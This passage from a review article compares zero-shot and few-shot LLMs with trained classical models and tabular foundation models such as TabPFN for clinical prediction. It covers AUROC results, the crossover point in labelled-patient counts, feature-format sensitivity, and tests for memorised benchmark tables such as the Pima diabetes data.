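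The Vanderbilt task was also hard for an LLM. Fifteen of the features came from the audit log, which records how staff use a patient's electronic file. Brown and colleagues chose them because they contributed most to CatBoost's predictions. Medical textbooks don't explain how a burst of activity in the file relates to whether the patient will be discharged the next day.

Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4 without examples was fairer than CatBoost in all 12 comparisons. They compared white with non-white patients, men with women, and people under 50 with older people, using two measures. One averages the gaps between groups in recall and false-positive rate. The other is the difference in how often the model flags each group. But a coin toss would be fairer still, because it treats every group alike, and the researchers doubt that fairness can justify using a model that predicts badly for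 everyone.

Brown and colleagues also tested the effect of making ages and other personal details less precise, or deleting them, as a hospital might want to do before sending records to an outside company. CatBoost's AUROC never changed by more than 0.003. GPT-4's moved up and down by up to about 0.03 without a clear pattern, and with labelled examples it fell from 0.61 to 0.53 on the intensive-care task when all demographic details were removed. They caution that other features may have stood in for the missing details in CatBoost's case.

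Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, judge LLMs more favourably. Their benchmark covers 15 LLMs, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and 11 conventional models. For structured data, they used 17 physiological measurements per day from MIMIC-IV, with 8,750 patients for training and 200 for testing. In a second condition, they trained the conventional models on only ten patients, five with the outcome and five without. The study's preprint (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results for both conditions. In the table below, LSTM, AdaCare and ConCare are neural networks that process a patient's measurements in chronological order.

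| Trained model | Death, ten patients | Death, 8,750 patients | Readmission, ten patients | Readmission, 8,750 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| CatBoost | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| AdaCare | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| ConCare | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o had the best LLM score for predicting death, 0.86, which beat every model trained on ten patients and even the tree models trained on 8,750. For predicting readmission within 30 days, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.74. GPT-5 scored 0.81 for death and 0.66 for readmission. The fully trained networks scored well above all of them.

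GPT-4o's 0.86 is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu and colleagues call it zero-shot, but the final paper attributes it to a prompt that contained examples (in-context learning). Without the examples, the same prompt gave 0.76, below the 0.80 AdaCare reached after training on ten patients. Only 17 of the 200 test patients died, so the estimates are rough, with standard deviations of 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for the ten-patient AdaCare. Those figures don't include the variation from the choice of ten training patients. The task also isn't a real forecast, because the measurements cover the whole stay up to death or discharge.

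The tree models may also have had a poor version of the data. *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) used MIMIC-IV too, but gave LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, a count of every clinical code in the record. LightGBM predicted death in hospital from only the first 24 hours of data with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.71 for the best tree model in ClinicRealm. Llama-3.3-70B, given the same kind of record as text, scored 0.827 for death, 0.639 for stays longer than a week and 0.527 for readmission. LightGBM scored 0.862 for long stays and 0.776 for readmission. Prompting Llama to reason step by step lowered all three of its scores, and its score for death fell to 0.678.

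ClinicRealm's other structured dataset covers 485 Covid-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. CatBoost needed only ten training patients to predict death with an AUROC of 0.994, while the best LLM, GPT-4o, scored 0.968. LLMs therefore don't always outperform classical models when labels are scarce.

LLMs did best on text. DeepSeek-R1 predicted death from notes written in the first 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.908, and GPT-5 did so with an AUROC of 0.898. Both scored higher than GatorTron, a smaller language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task (0.880). GPT-5 scored 0.976 on discharge summaries, but clinicians already know how the stay ended when they write them. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "deceased" and still describe this task as classifying documents rather than predicting the future. Adding the structured data to the summaries lowered GPT-5's score to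 0.920.

Five clinicians also read the LLMs' explanations. Of 60 false alarms, 28% involved a factual error, such as a disease the patient did not have. The paper attributes 100% of missed cases to flawed reasoning, but the clinicians had examined only one missed case.

### Tests of newer models

The most recent LLM in these comparisons is GPT-5.6-Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, chose it from nine OpenAI models, the oldest being GPT-4o, after testing them on separate patients. They turned the records of people with one of five types of cancer into short descriptions and asked the model for each person's probability of being alive at half-year intervals up to ten years. They compared it with random survival forests, which are random forests adapted to predict the time until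 death, and trained a separate forest for each cancer and dataset.

The test included 5,010 patients from the public dataset MSK-CHORD and 18,208 from the private records of the Providence hospital network. According to Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, the Providence records could not have been in any LLM's pretraining data, so memorised test data is unlikely to explain the results there.

GPT-5.6-Sol came close to the forest's accuracy in estimating how long patients would live. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the forest. For prostate cancer, its error was smaller than the forest's, at 5.52 years compared with 6.58. Because many patients were still alive when the data ended, these errors depend on estimated dates of death.

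GPT-5.6-Sol was worse than the forest at predicting which patients would die sooner, as measured by the c-index, which extends the AUROC to survival times. Among pairs of patients where the data show who died first, the c-index is the share in which the model gave that patient the higher risk. The forest had the higher c-index for all five cancers in both datasets. For lung cancer, it scored 0.76 against GPT-5.6-Sol's 0.72 in MSK-CHORD and 0.75 against 0.71 at Providence. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, it scored 0.82 against 0.75. GPT-5.6-Sol also failed a statistical test of calibration in all ten cases, while the forest passed six. GPT-5.6-Sol tended to underestimate survival at longer horizons.

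Results vary considerably in other recent tests. GPT-5.3 Instant came fairly close to XGBoost in Kuo and colleagues' trial on patients with bleeding in the brain. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions* (June 2026) found almost no gap in predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.749 and 0.764, and three classical models scored between 0.749 and 0.759. The classical models did better on average precision (0.38 to 0.40 against 0.33 to 0.35), which gives more weight to the patients at the top of the ranking.

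At the other extreme, *TRIAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on hospital measurements taken at irregular times. The paper scored models by area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 trailed GRU-D, a neural network designed for such data, by 7 points on one benchmark and by 47 on another.

None of these studies tested a GPT-6 model. The 2026 models they tested all come from OpenAI, apart from small or older open models.

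### Two readings of the gap

Brown and colleagues conclude that LLMs without fine-tuning predict less well than locally trained models, though they note that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. Zhu and colleagues conclude that modern LLMs have become competitive. To compare results across tasks, one can ask how much of the trained model's advantage over chance the LLM achieves:

share = (AUROC of the LLM − 0.5) / (AUROC of the trained model − 0.5)

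| LLM | Task | LLM | Trained model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Brown and colleagues) | Move to intensive care | 0.602 | 0.894 | 26% |
| GPT-4 (Zhi and colleagues) | Heart attack | 0.69 | 0.77 | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Shin and Kim) | Death in hospital | 0.827 | 0.953 | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Shin and Kim) | Readmission | 0.527 | 0.776 | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Markus and Seinen) | Dementia | 0.742 | 0.841 | 71% |
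| GPT-5 (Zhu and colleagues) | Death in hospital | 0.813 | 0.943 | 71% |
| GPT-5 (Zhu and colleagues) | Readmission | 0.657 | 0.825 | 48% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (Kuo and colleagues) | Death in hospital | 0.874 | 0.913 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (Zambrano Chaves and colleagues) | Survival, lung cancer (c-index) | 0.72 | 0.76 | 85% |

The two 2026 models have the highest shares, which supports the view that the gap has narrowed, but their tasks also suited an LLM, since doctors have written a great deal about survival with cancer and after a brain haemorrhage. Comparing models on the same patients is a more reliable way to measure progress. GPT-4 beat its predecessor by 0.07 to 0.09 in the two older studies that tested both. But in ClinicRealm, GPT-5 scored lower than the best GPT-4o result for predicting death, although 17 deaths are too few to show which model is better.

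The task makes a larger difference. The same Llama model has a share of 72% for death and 10% for readmission. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, from March 2026, reports a similar pattern. The best of its 14 zero-shot models, DeepSeek-R1, predicted death with an AUROC of 0.942 but scored 0.604 to 0.711 on the other four hospital tasks. After fine-tuning for these tasks, Lang1-1B, a model with about a billion weights, averaged 0.852 across all five. Death depends largely on the body and the disease, which medical texts describe, while readmission also depends on the hospital's practices and the patient's circumstances at home.

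The amount of training data explains the rest of the disagreement. In ClinicRealm, an LLM with a good prompt may beat a model trained on ten patients, but it loses to a suitable model trained on thousands. Zhu and colleagues call specialized models the "gold standard" for structured records when there is enough training data, and their results agree with Brown's on this point.

### What a model learns from local patients

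A trained model learns the base rate from its data. About 2% of the Dutch patients developed dementia, and training set the LASSO regression's constant term to match, whereas the LLM's predictions were not fitted to that rate. This difference affects calibration and the choice of threshold but not the AUROC, so it can't explain why LASSO also ranked the patients better.

A classical model with ample training data also learns how a site defines the label. In ClinicRealm, a patient who dies within 30 days of leaving hospital counts as readmitted. In the UK Biobank study, Zhi and colleagues say they identified heart attacks by the diagnosis codes I22, for a repeat attack soon after a first one, and 412, for an old attack. The ordinary code for a new heart attack is I21. If the paper gives the codes correctly, GPT-4 estimated the risk of one outcome and the researchers scored it against another,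 while the classical models learned the actual label from examples.

Doctors' choices about which tests to order are a third source of information. They order some tests only when they are worried, so the mere presence of a test in the record can predict a bad outcome. In Shin and Kim's study, LightGBM could use this information because its features were counts of recorded codes. Brown and colleagues entered missing numbers as −1, which CatBoost can learn to treat as a separate case but an LLM may mistake for a measurement.

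Some of these habits contradict medical knowledge. In the UK Biobank sample, none of the 316 people with heart attacks had a record of obesity, compared with 24 of the 374 others, even though the heart-attack group had the higher median body mass index. A classical model trained on this sample would learn to associate recorded obesity with a lower risk of heart attack, which improves its score on similar records but could do harm elsewhere.

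Finally, a trained model can learn interactions between features. A tree model, for example, can find that a laboratory value matters only in older patients. These interactions seem to matter less than one might expect. The LASSO regression that Markus and Seinen used had no interaction terms, yet it beat the LLM by about 0.1 just by giving each feature a better weight. In UK Biobank, plain logistic regression (0.77) did about as well as the random forest (0.76).

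Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also tested the models with fewer features. Given only the stage and progression of lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, GPT-5.6-Sol and the survival forest had the same c-index, 0.70. Adding all the other features raised the forest's c-index to 0.76 and the LLM's to 0.72. Training gave the forest no advantage in using stage and progression, which the LLM could already interpret, but it helped the forest get more out of the mutations, laboratory values and other details.

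A model trained at one hospital may perform worse at another. Shin and Kim tested their trained model, without retraining, on EHRSHOT, a dataset from outside MIMIC-IV. Its average AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.77. It predicted an average probability of 57% for a long stay, but only 31% of the patients had one.

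## What happens when there are few labelled patients

With thousands of labelled patients, training a classical model is usually the better choice. Many clinics have far fewer, because the disease is rare, the test is new or each label requires an expensive procedure. A classical model then has little data to learn from, while an LLM has the same medical knowledge whether the clinic has ten labelled patients or ten thousand. As labelled patients accumulate, the classical model should become as accurate as the LLM. Several recent studies examine how many patients this takes.

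### Two learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of patients in its training data. Suppose that a classical model trained on n patients has an AUROC of

AUROC(n) = 0.85 − 0.6/√n

The 0.85 is the best score this kind of model could reach with these features, and 0.6/√n is the loss from learning on a small sample. Suppose also that an LLM with a zero-shot prompt scores 0.78 on the same patients. It uses no labelled patients, so its score does not change with n.

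| Labelled patients | Classical model | Zero-shot LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

These invented curves cross at about 73 patients, where 0.6/√n equals 0.07. For a ceiling a, a loss of c/√n and an LLM that scores L, the crossover is at

n* = (c / (a − L))²

Small changes in the LLM's score, L, greatly change how many labelled patients the classical model needs to match it. The classical model would need 30 patients to match an LLM scoring 0.74, and 400 to match one scoring 0.82. It would never match an LLM scoring above 0.85.

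Real learning curves are less regular than this made-up example. A few-shot LLM also has a learning curve, because it can pick up local patterns from the patients in its prompt. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) finds the crossover by fitting power laws, the same type of curve used in the example.

### Tabular foundation models

Random forests and logistic regression learn only from the labelled patients, so they are weak baselines when there are ten or twenty. Tabular foundation models are stronger baselines because, like language models, they are pretrained, although what they learn from pretraining concerns tables in general rather than medicine. The best known is TabPFN, from Prior Labs.

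Most of the pretraining tables are artificial. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) made tables for Google's version, *TabFM*, with a program that draws a random network of causes and effects, runs random values through it and records the results as columns. The program then hides the labels of some rows, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the hidden labels better from the other rows. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a first training stage for *TabAbax* of 500,000 steps with 64 tables each, or 32 million tables.

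To use TabPFN, a clinic enters its labelled patients together with the new patient, and the trained network returns a probability in one pass. As in few-shot prompting, the weights don't change, but the input consists of numbers and the network has no information about what they measure, so it processes glucose like any other column.

As *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the network approximates a Bayesian calculation, which one can write as

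P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, φ) P(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the set of labelled patients, x the new patient's features, y the new patient's label and φ one process that could have produced such data. The integral averages the predictions of all these processes, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled patients better. Many processes fit ten patients, so the average stays away from extreme probabilities. A decision tree fitted to the same ten patients may depend on a single split that arose by chance.

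The last step in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) is a weighted vote among the labelled patients, in which those most similar to the new patient count more. If three patients labelled 1, 0 and 1 have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted risk is 0.7.

The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 features. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) introduced the current version, which can handle a million rows and 6,000 features. TabICL, a competing model, condenses each row into a single vector before comparing patients, and TabPFN-3 adopted that design.

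On general benchmarks, these models have overtaken boosted trees. TabArena, with 51 tables, and BeyondArena, with 142, rank methods by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times for every loss. Cheng and colleagues list these ratings from October 2026:

| Method | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| Causilo | 1,780 | 1,329 |
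| TabAbax | 1,676 | 1,238 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,410 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | 1,359 | 1,113 |

TabPFN-3.5 and Nvidia's Kumo Tabular rank higher still. According to *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), the largest Kumo model comes first on eight benchmarks. Kumo Tabular is also fully open, while Prior Labs licenses the weights of TabPFN-3.5 for non-commercial use only.

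BeyondArena does not cover clinics with only tens of patients, because its smallest class of tables has 100 to 1,000 training rows, as defined in *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduced it. There is less evidence from smaller medical samples, but it agrees with BeyondArena's results. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of childhood anaemia, TabPFN had a higher AUROC than three conventional models when a country had training data for fewer than about 200 children. With more data, XGBoost and LightGBM matched TabPFN.

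With ample medical data, a pretrained model's advantage can disappear or reverse. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for TabPFN-3 against 0.828 for XGBoost on a diabetes table, and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart table. Both differences are well within the reported variation. On MIMIC data, XGBoost scored higher, at 0.819 against 0.792.

Cheng and colleagues point out a limitation that could matter in medicine. Their program discards artificial tables whose labels are too hard to predict from the features, so the network trains less on weak signals and noisy data, which are common in clinical tables.

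### Ten, twenty or fifty patients

Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, compared two LLMs, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with logistic regression, a random forest, LightGBM, TabPFN and TabICL. Bigan and Dufour both work for TinyPred, a company in Paris, and the paper has no authors from outside it. They chose three tasks:

| Task | Patients | With the outcome | Features | Data published |
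|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days, emergency patients with sepsis | 1,205 | 191 | 20 | January 2024 |
| Spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes | 462 | 258 | 8 | March 2025 |
| Acute promyelocytic or acute myeloid leukaemia | 584 | 72 (promyelocytic) | 10 | May 2024 |

GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023 and Llama's in December 2023, so neither model could have memorised these tables during pretraining.

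The models learned from 10, 20 or 50 patients and made predictions for 400 others. The LLMs received the labelled patients in a few-shot prompt and answered with a single category, such as "survives" or "dies". Bigan and Dufour used the probability of that answer as the score.

Results from one set of ten training patients would depend heavily on which patients were in it. Ordinary cross-validation, in which researchers train on most of the data and test on a small remainder in rotation, does little to measure this effect because the training sets are nearly identical. Bigan and Dufour instead trained on one small group at a time and tested on the rest. For a training size of 10, they drew 410 patients, divided them into 41 groups of ten with roughly the same share of sick patients in each, and picked nine groups at random to train on. Each test used the other 400 patients. For a training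 size of 50, they drew 450 patients, which gave exactly nine groups. Because the nine training sets have no patients in common and the test sets overlap almost completely, differences between the nine results come mainly from the choice of training patients.

With 10 training patients, both LLMs had a significantly higher average AUROC than the five other models on all three tasks. With 20, this was still true for sepsis and gastric cancer but not for leukaemia. The LLMs scored between 0.78 and 0.94 with 10 patients, about as high as the conventional models scored with 50.

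The LLMs' scores also varied less across the nine training sets, with a standard deviation between a half and a fifteenth of that of the conventional models. A conventional model matched or beat an LLM when trained on some sets of ten patients, but not on most. This variation matters to a clinic because it has only one set of patients.

The small variation suggests that the labelled patients had little influence on the LLMs. A group of ten sepsis patients contains only one or two deaths, which is hardly enough for any model to learn what distinguishes the patients who die. But the smallest training size was 10, so the study didn't measure how well the same LLMs would do with no labelled patients.

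Bigan and Dufour removed the medical context to test where the LLMs' advantage over the conventional models came from. They replaced the feature names with codes such as C0 and C1, rescaled the values, called the outcomes 0 and 1, and described the task as classifying a "sample". The statistical patterns remained, but the LLMs' advantage disappeared.

They also removed the context one part at a time. Leaving out the units made no difference. Shuffling the feature names or replacing them with codes lowered the AUROC for sepsis and leukaemia, but it stayed above the level without any context. These changes did little harm for gastric cancer, probably because values such as "T3", a tumour stage, are informative without the feature name.

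The LLMs' raw probabilities were almost all close to 0 or 1 and had very poor Brier scores. Bigan and Dufour recalibrated them on the same 10 to 50 training patients, holding out one patient at a time whatever the size of the set. The Brier scores were then similar to those of the best conventional models. Beta calibration worked best overall, while Platt scaling squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow range.

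Averaged over the nine training sets, the recalibrated risks were reasonably accurate, but the curves for individual sets differed widely, so a clinic might not get the same result from its own ten patients. Bigan and Dufour also acknowledge that they did not recalibrate the conventional models, which might have improved in the same way.

### Early kidney disease in Bangladesh

Chronic kidney disease causes few symptoms at first, and the standard tests require a laboratory. Kabir and Munira (*LLM4CKD*, 2026) studied whether LLMs could detect the disease from simpler information. Their data covered 284 adults from a district in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early-stage disease. They excluded the two laboratory measurements that define the diagnosis and kept 24 other features, including age, blood pressure history, sleep and red blood cells in the urine.

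They first tested five fairly small LLMs with no labelled patients in the prompt. Each prompt was written as an instruction or a chat, described the patient in a list or in sentences, and included all 24 features or a selected subset. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| LLM | Prompt | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
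| Llama-3-8B | Chat, sentences | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction, list | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | Chat, list | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Instruction, list | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Chat, sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chat, list | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chat, sentences | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A change of format that a doctor would hardly notice could move the same model from near chance to useful, or the reverse. Google's Gemma-2-9B did worse with the selected features in most formats.

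Nobody can tell in advance which prompt will work, so finding the best one takes labelled patients. The selected features also depend on labels, because they came from an earlier machine-learning analysis that used the labels of these same Bangladeshi patients. The better "zero-shot" scores therefore depend indirectly on far more labelled patients than the prompt contains.

For the comparison with trained models, Kabir and Munira kept the selected features and held back 57 people for testing, 22 of whom had the disease. They repeated the test with five random splits. The other models in this table are TabPFN, NODE (a neural network built from tree-like layers) and an ordinary neural network.

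| Labelled patients | Qwen-3-8B | TabPFN | NODE | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Qwen had a clear lead over TabPFN with four labelled patients but lost it with eight. Its recall fell from 87% to 51%, while its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.867 to 0.877. The additional examples lowered its scores, so fewer sick people passed the threshold of 0.5, but they did not damage its ranking of patients. GPT-4o-mini was steadier, staying at about 0.80 throughout, a level that TabPFN passed only with 32 patients.

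The trained models had some unusually easy patterns to learn. In this dataset, everyone aged 60 or over had kidney disease, as did everyone with red blood cells in the urine. The ordinary neural network gave both features high importance. Most of the LLMs ranked them lower and gave more weight to diabetes, anaemia or obesity, which are reasonable risk factors in general but predicted the disease less reliably in this sample.

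Kabir and Munira also compared zero-shot LLMs with five existing screening tools that estimate the risk of kidney disease using fixed rules. The tools had balanced accuracies of 0.76 to 0.81, and the LLMs 0.73 to 0.79. The best tool, by Thakkinstian, beat every LLM, even though its features were not selected on this dataset. The LLMs had lower (better) Brier scores in nearly all comparisons, but the Brier score also penalises a tool for being calibrated to a different population.

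On a second dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in India, TabPFN's score rose from about 0.85 with four labelled patients to 0.94 with 32. The best LLMs reached about 0.92. These patients were probably easier to classify because many may have had advanced disease, though the hospital file does not record the stage.

### Using an LLM to build the trees

A prompted LLM has to process every new patient's data, but *FORESTLLM* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o only to build a small random forest, which then makes predictions without GPT-4o.

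An ordinary decision tree chooses the split that best separates the labelled patients, and with four or eight patients almost any feature may do that by chance. In ForestLLM, GPT-4o receives the labelled patients as text, a summary of the feature values of many unlabelled patients, and the position in the tree. It proposes splits and rates each one on whether the feature could plausibly cause the outcome and on how well the split fits the data. The split with the highest product of the two ratings goes into the tree. Once a tree is complete, GPT-4o receives the rule that leads to each final group, together with some labelled examples, and assigns the group a label. Each new patient goes through all the trees and gets the label that most of them assign.

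Yang and colleagues tested the method on the 918-record heart file, the US diabetes survey and a gallstone dataset that appeared after GPT-4o's training cutoff. TABLET, the other LLM method in this table, gives GPT-4o instructions and labelled examples and asks it for each prediction directly. All figures are AUROCs averaged over ten random splits.

| Table | Labelled patients | Random forest | TabPFN | GPT-4o (TABLET) | ForestLLM |
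|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4 | 0.711 | 0.767 | 0.858 | 0.887 |
| Heart | 8 | 0.721 | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.896 |
| Heart | 16 | 0.840 | 0.880 | 0.857 | 0.898 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 0.526 | 0.605 | 0.702 | 0.700 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.605 | 0.613 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Diabetes | 16 | 0.611 | 0.630 | 0.701 | 0.705 |
| Gallstones | 4 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.565 | 0.658 |
| Gallstones | 8 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.653 |
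| Gallstones | 16 | 0.591 | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.662 |

XGBoost scored exactly 0.500 with four labelled rows on every table, which means it had learned nothing.

ForestLLM did best on the heart and gallstone tables and about as well as direct prompting on diabetes. But it had an advantage over the random forest and TabPFN because it could use all the patients outside the test set without their labels. Its performance fell when Yang and colleagues removed these unlabelled patients. SCARF, a neural network that also learns from unlabelled rows but contains no LLM, reached 0.891 on the heart data with 16 labelled patients, close to ForestLLM's 0.898.

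The public heart and diabetes tables may have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data, so the gallstone result is more informative. On the gallstone data, direct prompting was hardly better than chance, while ForestLLM reached 0.66. That is still weak, but the difference suggests that an LLM's knowledge can be more useful for choosing which features to examine than for classifying individual patients.

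The direct prompts hardly benefited from more examples. On the heart data, TABLET's score stayed at 0.86 as the number of labelled patients rose from 4 to 16. LIFT, which also prompts GPT-4o with labelled examples but presents them differently, fell from 0.65 with 4 patients to 0.57 with 16.

### Where the crossover falls

| Study and task | LLM | Trained model | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigan and Dufour, sepsis and gastric cancer | GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B | Best of five | LLM lead clear at 20 patients, not at 50 |
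| Bigan and Dufour, leukaemia | GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B | Best of five | LLM lead clear at 10 patients, not at 20 |
| Kabir and Munira, Bangladesh | Qwen-3-8B | TabPFN | TabPFN ahead at 8, behind at 16, ahead at 32 |
| Yang and colleagues, heart | GPT-4o (TABLET) | TabPFN | Between 8 and 16 |
| Yang and colleagues, diabetes | GPT-4o (TABLET) | TabPFN | Above 16 |
| Yang and colleagues, gallstones | GPT-4o (TABLET) | TabPFN | At 4 or fewer |

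Most of these crossovers happen below 50 labelled patients, but that threshold may not hold in other clinics. In Yang's study alone, GPT-4o lost its lead at three different numbers of patients, because it was good at recognising heart disease and poor at recognising gallstones. In ClinicRealm, CatBoost overtook GPT-4o in predicting death from Covid-19 after training on only ten patients.

The crossover also depends on which model is compared with prompting and which measure is used. With 16 labelled heart patients, TabPFN had overtaken direct prompting but the random forest had not. In Bangladesh, Qwen trailed NODE by 0.04 in balanced accuracy with eight labelled patients, but adjusting Qwen's threshold would largely remove the difference, because the problem was the overall level of its scores, not how they ranked patients.

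The number of patients can be misleading, because a model needs examples of the disease. The outcomes in all three studies were fairly common, affecting at least 12% of patients. Only about 2% of the Dutch patients in Markus and Seinen's study developed dementia. At that rate, a random sample of ten people has an 18% chance of including at least one case, and collecting ten cases takes about 500 people. For a rare disease, the crossover could therefore come at hundreds or thousands of patients, even if the classical model learns quickly from each case.

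Both kinds of model have also improved since these tests. The LLMs were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and models with seven to nine billion weights, all well behind the current GPT-6 family. The studies by Bigan and Dufour and by Yang used versions of TabPFN older than TabPFN-3. A stronger LLM would raise the number of labelled patients a tabular model needs to overtake it, and a stronger tabular model would lower that number.

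A clinic with only 20 labelled patients can't easily find out which side of the crossover it is on. Bigan and Dufour could measure the difference because they had another 400 patients with known outcomes. If a clinic used all 20 for testing, ten sick and ten healthy, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.10, and no patients would be left for training. Bigan and Dufour suggest sharing a model with other hospitals, which can test it on their own patients.

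## Memorised datasets and unequal tests

Bigan and Dufour chose tables published after their LLMs' training data ended. Most other comparisons used old public tables whose contents, including the answers, may have been in an LLM's training data. Other faults have favoured classical models, so a published gap between LLMs and classical models can be wrong in either direction.

### How a table becomes part of an LLM

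The Pima data circulate as a plain text file with one woman per line, and the last value on each line is her label. Copies are on Kaggle and OpenML, another site for sharing data. If a text occurs often enough in an LLM's training data, the model can reproduce it exactly. When a researcher asks about a woman from the file, the model may therefore have memorised the answer. Holding back 20% of the rows does not prevent this, because the LLM may have trained on the whole file.

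Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for this:

- **Header test:** The prompt contains the first rows of the file and breaks off partway through a row. The LLM passes if it continues with at least the next row exactly as it stands in the file.
- **Row completion:** The prompt contains consecutive rows from a random place in the file, and the LLM must write the next one exactly.
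- **Feature completion:** The prompt contains one row with a single value missing. The researchers pick a column whose values are highly varied. In the Pima data this is the diabetes pedigree function, a score for family history with values such as 0.627.
- **First token:** The prompt is the same as for row completion, but only the first token of the answer counts. The researchers compare the result with the best statistical guess.

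Nobody can work out a pedigree score of 0.627 from a woman's age and glucose, so a model that gives the exact value is strong evidence that it memorised the table. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it didn't, since the model may have stored the table even if these prompts don't retrieve it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both passed the header test on the Pima data. GPT-4 reproduced 79 of 250 rows exactly and filled in 243 of 250 pedigree scores correctly, while GPT-3.5 completed 18 rows and 237 scores. Row completion is harder because it also depends on the order of the women in the file. GPT-4 got the first token right 38% of the time, compared with 25% for the best statistical guess. Four open models, including Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-405B, passed the header test on this table but failed row completion.

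### Whether memory raises the score

To find out whether memory helps with prediction, Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 labelled examples and presented each table in four formats. The first used the original values and named the dataset. The second changed digits by about 1%, enough to make a row harder to recognise without changing the medical picture. The third also reworded the feature names, rounded the numbers and left out the dataset's name. The last replaced the names with X1, X2 and so on, and rescaled the values. These are GPT-4's results on the popular tables:

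| Table | Rows reproduced | Original | Digits changed | Reworded | No names | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 222 of 250 | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| Iris flowers | 125 of 136 | 99% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Wine | 84 of 164 | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| Pima diabetes | 79 of 250 | 74% | 73% | 73% | 62% | 78% |
| Adult income | 0 of 250 | 81% | 81% | 79% | 63% | 86% |

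Memory clearly inflated the Titanic score, which fell by 14 points when the researchers changed the digits and passenger names. The Pima score fell by one point, less than its standard error of two. If GPT-4 had retrieved the labels as reliably as the pedigree scores, it would have reached about 97% accuracy instead of 74%. It had memorised much of the Pima table but seems to have used little of that memory to predict the diagnosis.

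The same holds for Gemma-2-27B, which scored 70% on the original Pima values, 71% with changed digits and 72% with new wording. Sakib and colleagues also got their best LLM result, 74%, with Gemma, so that result is unlikely to come from memorised rows. Even with changed digits, though, a model could still have learned from published analyses that glucose is the best predictor.

Without feature names, GPT-4's accuracy on the Pima dataset was below the 65% achieved by predicting no diabetes for every woman. Its predictive ability came mostly from using the features' meanings.

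Bordt and colleagues also used five tables that were too new or too restricted to have been freely available online before 2022. One covered 102 patients in intensive or intermediate care. GPT-4 predicted which kind of care they were receiving with 69% accuracy on the original values and 71% on values with changed digits, so there was no sign of a memory effect. With the original values, it did not beat logistic regression on any of the five tables.

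### Newer tests for memorisation

Those results are from 2024, and the models are now several generations old. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) replaced exact reproduction with multiple-choice questions, which can detect weaker memorisation. The LLM picks either the correct missing values for a row or the one real row, each from five options. The paper tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

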